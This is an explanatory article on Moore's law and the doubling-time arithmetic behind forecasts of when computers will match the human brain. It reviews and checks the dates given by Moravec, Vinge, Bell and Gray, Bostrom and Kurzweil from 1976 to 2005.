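# Moore's law and the predicted turning points in computing power, from the 1990s to the 2030s

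## What Moore's law measures and how a trend becomes a date

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, about every two years in the version that the American engineer Gordon Moore gave in 1975. It began as a remark about manufacturing costs. Since the late 1980s, forecasters have extended it, along with several looser trends that go by the same name, to predict when computers will match the processing power of a human brain. Many expect something drastic to follow, such as machines that think as well as people or a sudden break in the pace of social change. An inflection date is a year in which a forecaster expects growth in computing to bring such a change. The best-known mostly fall between 2020 and 2045.

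A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. Computers use very large numbers of them to do arithmetic and store data. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Factories make chips in batches on thin round discs called wafers, then cut the wafers up. Moore's argument starts from the fact that processing a wafer costs roughly the same however many transistors each chip holds.

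### What Moore wrote in 1965 and 1975

In 1965 Moore ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, and the trade magazine *Electronics* had asked him to look ten years ahead. Integrated circuits then cost more than the same circuits made from separate parts, and the armed forces bought most of them. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that integrated circuits would become the cheaper option.

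Moore's reasoning rests on two opposing effects. Putting more components (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors) on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more parts, so each part gets cheaper. But a more crowded chip is also more likely to contain a defect, and past a certain number of components, the spoiled chips cost more than the crowding saves. Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. He expected this number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975, because it had been growing "at a rate of roughly a factor of two per year". According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964.

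Ten years later, Moore (1975) checked the result in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. He reported that complexity had roughly doubled every year since 1959, an increase of about 65,000 times, and split that increase into its causes. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these give a factor of 640, which leaves about 100 for what Moore called "cleverness", meaning layouts that waste less of the surface. Intel, the company he had since co-founded, was about to sell a type of memory chip with almost no waste left to remove, so he expected better layouts to add at most another factor of four. He predicted that growth would then slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

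The 1975 check was less exact than it looked. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi points out that the memory chip at the end of Moore's curve stored 16,384 bits, but Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components and then calculated as if it had 64,000. Intel soon withdrew the chip. A factor of two is only one doubling in sixteen, so the trend survives the correction. More importantly, Moore changed what he counted, from the chip with the lowest cost per component in 1965 to the most complex chip on offer in 1975. He also got the timing of the slowdown slightly wrong, and conceded in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that the slope had changed immediately. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* put the average doubling time from 1975 to 2005 at 21 months, and Our World in Data finds a doubling about every two years for more than half a century.

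### Four quantities under one name

Moore once complained that people had attached his name to everything that grows exponentially. Four such quantities matter for the forecasts, and each has its own doubling time.

Transistors per chip is the original measure, but even its doubling time depends on the type of chip. In *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), the lithography specialist Chris Mack gives about two years for processors and about 18 months for memory chips, which are simpler to design. Intel's processors went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, an average of just over 24 months per doubling. Within that stretch, Tuomi found doubling times of 22, 33 and 54 months.

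Moore himself cared about cost per transistor. By his account, chipmakers sold finished silicon for around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he was in the business. If the price of an area holds steady while the number of transistors on it doubles, the cost of each one halves. This pattern had begun to weaken by 2015, when Mack reported in IEEE Spectrum that the manufacturing cost of an area of silicon had risen about 10% a year over the previous decade while the area per transistor shrank about 25% a year. Together, these changes cut the cost per transistor by some 17% a year, halving it every three and a half years.

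Forecasters of the 1980s and 1990s mostly measured processor speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. A single instruction may handle one bit or a thousand, so two machines with equal MIPS ratings can do very different amounts of work. The usual measure now is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which counts arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. A FLOP/s figure means little without its precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. The same chip has a higher rating at 16 bits than at 32 because 16-bit arithmetic is faster, though less exact. Manufacturers also tend to quote peak performance, a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which real programs rarely reach.

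Estimates of how fast computing speed grew differ by about a factor of two. Tuomi fitted Intel's own MIPS ratings from 1971 to 1995 and found a doubling time of somewhat more than three years. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, found a doubling time of 1.45 years for personal computers between 1981 and 2009. Their data include the late 1990s, when clock speeds (the rate at which a processor steps through its work) jumped. Tuomi's data end before most of that jump. They also include the cheap and low-power versions of each processor, which probably lowers his growth rate.

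Most forecasts that give a date are based on price-performance, which is how much computing speed a dollar buys after inflation. Economists measure it by tracking how fast the price of a computer of fixed quality falls. Tuomi's summary of the studies available around 1990 gives falls of 20 to 30% a year, rates at which a price halves in 37 and 23 months. (Tuomi prints 45 and 32 months, which are the doubling times for a *rise* of 20 or 30% a year.) Later estimates that he cites differ widely, even for nearly the same years and machines. Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport found that desktop prices fell 41% a year from 1994 to 1999, halving every 16 months, while Pakes proposed 17% a year for 1995 to 2000, a halving every 45 months.

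For about four decades, shrinking transistors moved all four quantities in the same direction. More transistors fitted on a chip, and each one cost less and switched faster. Moore had noticed in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit area. Engineers later formalised this effect as Dennard scaling, which broke down around 2005.

The four do not have to change together, though. Clock speeds levelled off about 2005 (Friedman and Hanbicki, 2021, *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*), while transistor counts kept rising. Designers then used the extra transistors to add processing cores, which speed up only programs that can divide their work. Slow links between processor and memory can limit a computer's performance however many transistors it has. If lithography, the printing of patterns on silicon, becomes more expensive, transistors can stop getting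 cheaper even while the number per chip grows.

### Where the 18 months came from

The best-known version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, is in neither of Moore's papers. "I never said 18 months," he told Gibbs (1997), in *Gordon E. Moore*. In an interview with Engineer Live, he guessed that the figure came from Dave House, a colleague at Intel, and described computing power. According to Tuomi, the reasoning was that transistor counts doubled every two years and clock speeds also rose, so performance had to double in less than two years.

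Tuomi does not believe this origin, because people were already quoting 18 months in the 1980s, when clock speeds were rising slowly. But his own numbers undercut this objection. He has clock speeds growing about fourfold in the first decade of personal computers, or doubling about every five years. If transistor counts double every two years, the product of the two doubles about every 17 months. House seems to have done this calculation, though it is crude because doubling the transistors does not make a processor twice as fast.

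The 18-month figure also had some basis in transistor counts. "For a while we were doubling every 18 months," Moore said in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*. By the late 1990s the figure was associated with his name anyway. In Intel's *Keynote Transcript* from September 1997, the host introduces him with a story in which Moore goes fishing, catches 18 fish and settles on 18 months. In 2002, Intel's website attributed the figure to the 1965 paper.

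A doubling every 18 months badly overstates the growth in transistors on processors. Starting from Intel's 2,250 in 1971, it gives almost 1.5 billion by 2000, about 35 times what the Pentium 4 had. It does describe the speed of personal computers well, since Koomey and colleagues measured almost exactly that rate. Forecasters have to be clear whether they mean transistors or speed, because the wait for a given level is a quarter shorter with a doubling time of 18 months than with 24.

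### The formula behind the dates

Most dated forecasts come out of one line of arithmetic. If the computing available today doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t/T*. Set that factor equal to the gap between what a forecaster thinks is necessary and what exists, solve for *t*, and the result is:

**years to wait = doubling time × log2(computing needed ÷ computing available)**

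The base-2 logarithm counts doublings. Suppose a forecaster believes that a machine needs 10^15 operations per second to do what a brain does (an estimate of this kind is called brain-equivalent computing) and that an affordable machine today performs 10^12. Closing this thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings, since ten doublings multiply the speed by 1,024, and the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

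| Gap to close | Doublings | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 5 years | 6.6 years | 8.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | 25 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years | 50 years |

The table also shows that if a forecaster sets the requirement ten times too low, the date slips by 3.3 doublings, whether the gap was a thousandfold or a millionfold. This is why forecasters can accept very rough estimates of the brain's computing power. Tuomi, however, understates the effect, writing that tenfold errors in the physical limits of chips would shift the date of reaching them by "at most a few months". At 18 months per doubling, the shift is five years.

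An error in the doubling time, by contrast, shifts the predicted date more the longer the forecast. In 1965, Moore's yearly doubling implied that a chip with 64 million components, a million times as many as Fairchild's newest, would arrive in 1985. With the rates that the Los Angeles Times gives, nine doublings by 1975 and one every 21 months after that, the date is about 1994.

Any such forecast depends on three inputs: the requirement, the starting point and the doubling time. The requirement is usually the least certain, because nobody can measure a brain's operations per second the way an engineer measures a chip's. The starting point is often uncertain too. It may be the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer or of a $1,000 machine, and that speed may be peak or measured, at high or low precision. Only the ratio of requirement to starting point enters the formula, so a tenfold error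 in either shifts the date by the same amount. Budget also matters, since at equal price-performance a buyer willing to spend a thousand times more needs about ten fewer doublings.

The doubling time a forecaster uses depends on which of the four quantities it comes from and over which years, and using it assumes that the trend will hold. Accounts differ on why it held in the past. Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes Moore's law as a tool that Moore and his successors at Intel used to sell chips, beat competitors and, through shared industry roadmaps, set the pace for their suppliers. Tuomi denies that it drove anything and credits the industry's unusual economic conditions. Moore's own recollection supports Lécuyer. He writes that once companies recognised that a new manufacturing generation was arriving every three years, they moved to two years to get ahead of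 one another. On either account, the trend reflects what firms found worth paying for, so a forecaster who extends it by thirty years assumes that firms will keep spending on it.

The formula gives the year in which the hardware will exist. An inflection date also assumes that the expected change will happen once the hardware exists, and trends in chips provide no evidence for that. Software has to turn the added capacity into results, and Moore had seen capacity fail to produce them. In 1979, by Tuomi's account, he observed that most chips held far fewer components than factories could put on them, because engineers had not worked out what products would use so many. About twenty years later he remarked that many tasks took longer on his 196-megahertz Pentium with Windows 95 than they had on a 60-megahertz machine with Windows 3.1.

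## 1988 to 1998: brain comparisons and the first dates

Predicting when computers will match the brain requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Other forecasters borrowed theirs from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University. In the 1970s he was building a mobile robot that could see. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalls that his computer needed seconds to touch every point of one camera image and hours to match the views from two "eyes", while human vision does far more every tenth of a second. He concluded that computers were about a million times too slow, and he spent the next twenty years refining that number and working out when cheaper chips would make up the difference.

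### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's link between nerves and computers was the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it better than most of the brain, and roboticists had written programs that do similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, builds his estimate in four steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one reports on its own patch of the image, signalling either an edge (a difference in light between neighbouring points) or motion (a difference over time). One image therefore yields about a million detections.
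2. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
3. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second.

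The answer applies only to very efficient programs. It allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec concedes this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumes programmers will find shortcuts that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does as a whole, as they did for the retina.

Most of the uncertainty lies in the jump from retina to brain, which Moravec called a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. Even the factor of 100,000 is imprecise. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. The brain has only 30,000 times the volume of a full square centimetre of that thickness, so a factor of 100,000 would mean a retina of about a third of a square centimetre.

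The journal that published the paper also printed *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), in which the economist Robin Hanson and several others raised objections and Moravec replied. One commentator, Anders Sandberg, thought that brain and retinal tissue differ too much to compare by volume, so he compared neuron counts instead. The brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons and the retina 10^8, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. Multiplying this ratio by the retina's 1,000 MIPS gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, ten to a hundred times less than Moravec's figure, although Sandberg inferred that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small.

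Sandberg's second estimate was higher. He treated the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as about 10^8 small columns of neurons joined by 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals a second, the total is 10^16 operations per second.

Moravec replied that volume is the better guide. Two small neurons use as much of an animal's resources as one twice their size, so evolution should maximize computation per unit of volume rather than per cell. He acknowledged that an estimate based on the retina could be too high or too low. The retina may compute more per gram than the rest of the brain because it has to be both thin and very good at its job, or less because it has to stay transparent. Between them, Moravec and Sandberg had produced estimates from 10^12 to 10^16, a spread of 13 doublings, or 13 to 20 years at the growth rates of the time.

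Moravec also used chess to check his estimate. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov applies his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But there is no independent measure of that efficiency. If the brain estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible.

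### How the dates moved

The retina calculation was the third version of Moravec's estimate. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, had already estimated the millionfold gap in two other ways. He first estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a whole image of a million points. His laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, took 160 seconds to perform one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this figure tenfold because a program need not apply every operation to the whole image. For the second estimate, he multiplied 40 billion neurons by a thousand switches a second each and compared the result with the rate at which a PDP-10 could change state. A million machines of about 1 MIPS each would together perform 10^12 operations per second.

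Moravec based his first date on prices. A transistor cost $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and a cent in 1970. In 1976 a million dollars bought about a thousand small machines, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. He expected the cost of computing to fall 100-fold in the next five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and tenfold in the five years after that. On those assumptions, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines by 1986. His own chart showed a slower trend, a tenfold fall every five years, which would have reached that point in 1991. He repeated the ten-year figure in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), published in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*.

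John McCarthy, the founder of the Stanford laboratory and Moravec's adviser, rejected the whole approach. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the AI ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that existing computers could achieve it if someone programmed them well enough. For McCarthy, the field lacked knowledge of how to write the programs, and trends in transistor prices could not predict when it would gain that knowledge.

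Moravec's predicted date then slipped, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). His plan had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, and nobody mounted one. By the end of the 1970s he expected a sufficiently powerful supercomputer in about 20 years, provided that somebody spent as much on it as the weapons laboratories spent on theirs. In the mid-1980s he gave up on that too, and redid the calculation for his book *Mind Children* (1988). He scaled up the retina's billion operations a second by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations a second. For *Robot* (1998) he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the requirement to 10^14.

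| Year of forecast | Operations per second | Basis | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 10^12 | vision programs and neuron switching | a million dollars' worth of linked processors, about 1986 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | retina, scaled by neuron count | $10 million supercomputer before 2010; $1,000 computer by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | retina, scaled by volume | $1,000 computer in the 2020s |

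At 18 months per doubling, a tenfold rise in the requirement should have delayed the date by five years, but Moravec offset the delay with faster growth. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) plots the price-performance of 150 machines built since 1900 and finds a doubling time of two years up to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s. Moravec thus saw superexponential growth, in which the doubling time itself shrinks.

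Moravec's predicted date depends heavily on the doubling time. Personal computers ran at a little over 100 MIPS in 1997, about a millionth of his estimate for the human brain. Closing that gap takes 20 doublings, which would end in 2017 at one year each, 2027 at 18 months and 2037 at two years. Moravec writes that "the present rate" leads to the 2020s, but that date fits the 18-month doubling of the 1980s better than the yearly doubling he believed he was seeing.

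### Why cheap machines

Moravec could have named a much earlier year, because he expected supercomputers, which ran at a few million MIPS in 1998, to pass 100 million within about a decade. But he thought nobody would use them for AI. A $20 million machine was too valuable to spend on imitating one person when real people were cheap and physicists had simulations that no other computer could run. Human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. That is a 20,000-fold drop in price, or about 14 doublings, which add 21 years at 18 months each.

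Moravec had seen shrinking budgets hold AI back for most of his career. AI laboratories had $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Spending per machine fell about as fast as price-performance rose, so for thirty years a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec equates with an insect. After 1990 researchers had no cheaper kind of machine to move to, and the power available to a program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs that read text, recognised speech and drove vans across the country followed. Moravec inferred that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers.

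Hanson asked whose hardware Moravec meant. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, a funder could greatly speed up progress by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the best computer any AI researcher has, Moravec needed to show that the best computer had also stayed near 1 MIPS. Hanson also doubted that Moravec's examples were representative. Chess, vision and speech were the fields that many researchers had avoided because they looked limited by processor speed. Those researchers worked on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knows, where faster chips might not help.

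Moravec replied that in 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS, equal to two ordinary workstations. He also calculated that taking the equipment of 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would multiply their computing power by 100, equal to about seven years of hardware progress, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's own logic, even a field with a tenth of the money would then move faster. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but still held that computing power set the pace "under current circumstances".

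A few days later he quantified the disagreement. He supposed 1,000 researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a computer that costs the same. He also assumed that the computers start at 100 MIPS, that their price-performance doubles every year, and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS.

| Researchers kept | Computing per researcher | Hardware sufficient in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 times | year 20 |
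| 500 | 2 times | year 19 |
| 125 | 8 times | year 17 |
| 10 | 100 times | year 14 |

Moravec did not believe the table's bottom row. He argued that ten people could not do enough trial and error in 14 years, and that few customers would pay $10 million a year for the result. Hanson pointed out that the model had no rule for how discoveries depend on both people and machines. Without one, he noted, the cheapest plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became affordable. The table does show that money had a limited effect on Moravec's date, since giving ten people the whole field's computing shortened the wait only from 20 years to 14. This is also why Moravec rejected a call from another commentator, David Villa, for a supercomputer project for its own sake. Since computing power grows exponentially with time but only in proportion to money,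 Moravec was "happy to spend my time hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

### The argument over 2010

A dispute later arose over what Moravec had predicted in 1988. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec forecasts "strong AI" (roughly, AI as capable as a person) for about 2010, because by then a supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second. Yudkowsky uses the dialogue to argue that such a date depends on how much computing exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing AI requires at each level of knowledge, and Moravec had a graph for only the first of these.

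Several readers objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. The AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted the sentence at issue from *Mind Children*, in which Moravec writes that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary 10^13 operations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The prediction concerns hardware, and Christiano read Moravec as expecting transformative AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. The writer Gwern argued that Moravec treats computing power as a precondition for the research to properly start. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found predictions of brain-equivalent personal computers in 40 years (2028) and machines surpassing people in every important way within 50 (by 2038). Yudkowsky replied that Gwern's evidence was from 1998, and that Moravec might have revised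 an earlier and worse argument by then.

Moravec's other writings mostly support his defenders. In *The Universal Robot*, a talk for a NASA symposium in March 1993, he gives the same 10^13 operations per second and predicts robots that reason like people in 2030 to 2040, after three generations of simpler ones. In the 1998 preface he says *Mind Children* predicted human-like performance from $10,000 personal computers in forty years. He says the new book forecasts another forty years, which leads to 2038, about a decade after the date he had set for the hardware.

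But Moravec invited the confusion between hardware dates and AI dates. In his 2004 history, he introduces a list of his expectations for "human level robotic intelligence" and then gives dates for hardware. In 1998 he told Villa to expect AI around 2020 but told readers of his book to expect it around 2038. Yudkowsky's charge would better fit Moravec's view in the 1970s, when he held that a crash programme might achieve human equivalence within ten years. The argument about the three inputs applies equally to 2010, 2028 or 2038.

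### Vinge's window

At the same NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the forecast that made "the Singularity" a popular term. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defines it as the point at which technology produces intelligence greater than human. He argued that progress would then speed up so much that existing models of the future would stop working. In the abstract he predicts that the means to create such intelligence will exist "within thirty years", or by 2023. In the body of the paper he gives a specific range, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge writes, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

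Vinge bases these years "largely" on the steady progress of computer hardware over the previous decades, for which he cites Moravec, and does no arithmetic to get them. He lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware.

Vinge comes closest to deriving his window when he reports on a workshop that the Thinking Machines Corporation, the maker of the Connection Machine, held in August 1992. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window is that range with two or three years cut from each end, but he was dating superhuman intelligence rather than hardware. He also expected that writing the software would involve many false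 starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become "substantially more powerful" than a brain. If hardware matches the brain in the 2020s, his window leaves little time for that delay.

Vinge also allowed that the Singularity might never come. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, which might leave the machines of 1992 ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. If so, he wrote, engineers might find in the early 2000s that they could no longer automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware performance would level off.

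### Bell and Gray's two figures for 2047

*The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997), written for the fiftieth anniversary of the Association for Computing Machinery, forecasts computing power but not machine intelligence. Gordon Bell, former head of research and development at the computer maker Digital Equipment, and Jim Gray, both then at Microsoft, call it "safe" to predict that computers in 2047 will be at least 100,000 times more powerful than those of 1997. If processing, storage and networks kept improving by 60% a year, doubling about every 18 months, the factor would be 10 billion.

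The two figures differ by a factor of 100,000, entirely because of growth after 2010. Bell and Gray used a 1994 industry roadmap that projected 60% annual growth until 2010, which multiplies the transistors on a chip by about 450 in 13 years. The cautious forecast of a 100,000-fold increase then requires another factor of about 225 over the remaining 37 years. That is 16% a year, or a doubling every 4.7 years, about a third of the earlier speed. Even this forecast assumes that the chip trend holds for all 13 years, and it uses transistor counts as a stand-in for computing power.

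They use the technologist Peter Cochrane's estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, and write that computers could have this capacity by 2047 if trends continued. At their own growth rate, with a doubling every 18 months, the date would be about 2032, because a personal computer of 100 MIPS was 10 million times short and needed 23 doublings, or 35 years. On the safe figure, the same computer would reach only 10^13 by 2047, a hundredth of what they thought a brain needs. Bell noted that his past hardware forecasts had usually been too conservative and his software forecasts, such as the one for speech recognition, too optimistic.

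### Bostrom's range

The philosopher Nick Bostrom got much earlier dates than Moravec from the same trend because he used the fastest supercomputer rather than the cheapest useful machine. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) makes a case for expecting superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, within the first third of the 21st century. Bostrom starts from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second.

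Bostrom gives a range for the computing power needed to match the human brain. The lower end is Moravec's 10^14. He calculates the upper end by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He gives the product as 10^17, although it is 2.5 × 10^17. This calculation assumes that every signal counts, but Bostrom thought that the brain has a lot of redundancy and that the true value could be much lower.

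| Requirement | Doublings | 12 months each | Published | 18 months each | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | start of 2004 | 2004 | start of 2007 | 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | end of 2013 | 2015 | end of 2021 | 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | spring of 2015 | | start of 2024 | |

Three of Bostrom's four published years are one to two years later than the date formula gives, and he does not explain why. For the upper bound, he most likely used the unrounded product, since 2.5 × 10^17 gives his dates of 2015 and 2024. Bostrom notes that raising the upper estimate tenfold would add only three to five years.

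These years apply to the best supercomputer in the world. Bostrom allowed up to another decade before AI researchers would have such a machine, depending on funding. He also wrote that Moore's law "probably hasn't got much predictive power beyond, say, the next fifteen years", that is, until 2012. After that, forecasters would have to study what is physically feasible and accept much wider error bars. By this standard, the trend supports only the lower-bound dates, because the upper-bound dates, 2015 and 2024, fall after 2012.

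Bostrom, unlike Vinge, also estimated when the software would be ready. He expected researchers to copy the brain's methods of learning, and made "a wild guess" that neuroscience would discover enough of them in fifteen years, which again gave 2012. His main argument was that the cortex seems to start out as a general-purpose learner. When scientists rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. If experience shapes most of the cortex's wiring, researchers need to discover only a few learning rules and a rough starting layout. But no trend supports the fifteen-year guess, and a forecast of superintelligence depends on it as much as on the hardware estimate.

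He added four postscripts over the next decade. In 1998 he reported that the US government had ordered a machine of 10^13 operations per second for 2000, on or slightly ahead of schedule. In 2000 he wrote that Moore's law should now mean computing power per dollar, and that the figure to watch was the computing power that about $100 million could buy. In October 2005 he recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

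The same 2005 note raised the top of Bostrom's range. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine detail on a machine of about 2 × 10^13 operations per second. Bostrom scaled this up to 2 × 10^19 operations per second for a whole brain, a hundred times his old upper bound. The estimate would be ten times higher with the 10^11 neurons assumed in his original paper.

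In the last postscript, of March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that making a case for superintelligence by 2033 did not mean denying there was a case against it. All things considered, he put the probability at less than 50%.

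## 1999 to 2005: Kurzweil's accelerating curve and the dates 2023, 2029 and 2045

Bostrom trusted the hardware trend to continue for about fifteen years. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of reading machines and speech-recognition software, extended it through the entire 21st century. Between 1999 and 2005 he published three dates that people still quote: 2023 for a $1,000 computer with the capacity of a human brain, 2029 for a machine that can pass for a person in conversation, and 2045 for the Singularity. He derived each date differently, and only the first comes directly from a chart of computer prices.

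Kurzweil called the principle behind these predictions the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that each stage of an evolutionary process produces tools for the next, so the process keeps speeding up. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, and computing is the example he can measure best.

### Forty-nine machines on one chart

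Kurzweil plotted 49 "famous calculators and computers" by their price-performance, in instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The chart begins with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census and runs through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards. He found a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. Moravec's plot of 150 machines had curved in much the same way.

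He concluded that Moore's law described only the fifth technology to sustain the trend. Each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and a new technology takes over as the old one slows. He expected flat silicon chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. Kurzweil (2002), in *The future of accelerating intelligence*, was "confident that the acceleration of computing will survive" the end of Moore's law. But four past transitions are weak evidence for when a fifth will happen, and a ten-year delay would push back every later date by ten years.

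The upward bend depends heavily on the choice of machines. Kurzweil picked them for being famous, and fame is not a sampling rule. A census tabulator, a wartime codebreaking machine and a home computer do such different jobs that instruction counts are even harder to compare than usual. Price is just as awkward, because governments commissioned some of these machines and nobody ever sold them on an open market. Such problems matter most before 1940, where the points are few and the machines least alike, and those are the points that make early growth look slow. (Later researchers tested the bend statistically on larger data sets.)

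### What makes the curve bend

Kurzweil backed the chart with a small mathematical model. The fullest version is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. It has two main quantities: *V*, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The first version makes two assumptions:

- Computing power is proportional to knowledge: **V = c1 × W**
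- Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: **dW/dt = c2 × V**

The constants are c1 and c2, and dW/dt is the rate at which *W* grows. Together the two equations mean that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, so **W = W0 × e^(c1 × c2 × t)**. This is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time, like Moore's law. The feedback between computers and knowledge that is central to Kurzweil's verbal argument does not by itself shorten the doubling time.

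The shrinking comes from a third assumption, about money. Kurzweil supposes that spending on computing, *N*, also grows exponentially, and that knowledge grows in proportion to spending multiplied by computing power:

- **N = c3 × e^(c4 × t)**
- **dW/dt = c2 × N × V**

The growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to *N*. Whenever spending doubles, the doubling time of computing power halves. The solution, **W = W0 × exp((c1 × c2 × c3 ÷ c4) × e^(c4 × t))**, is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially. (The 2001 essay contains an algebra slip at this point. Its printed solution has an exponent that grows with the square of time, which also accelerates but much less sharply.)

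Kurzweil then fitted a curve of this type to his data. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the curve is:

**log10(S) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11**

For $1,000, it gives one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. It matches the first two of Kurzweil's doubling times well, at 2.8 years for 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years for 1950 to 1966. It gives a doubling time of 14 months for 2000 and does not reach the 12 months Kurzweil reported until 2015.

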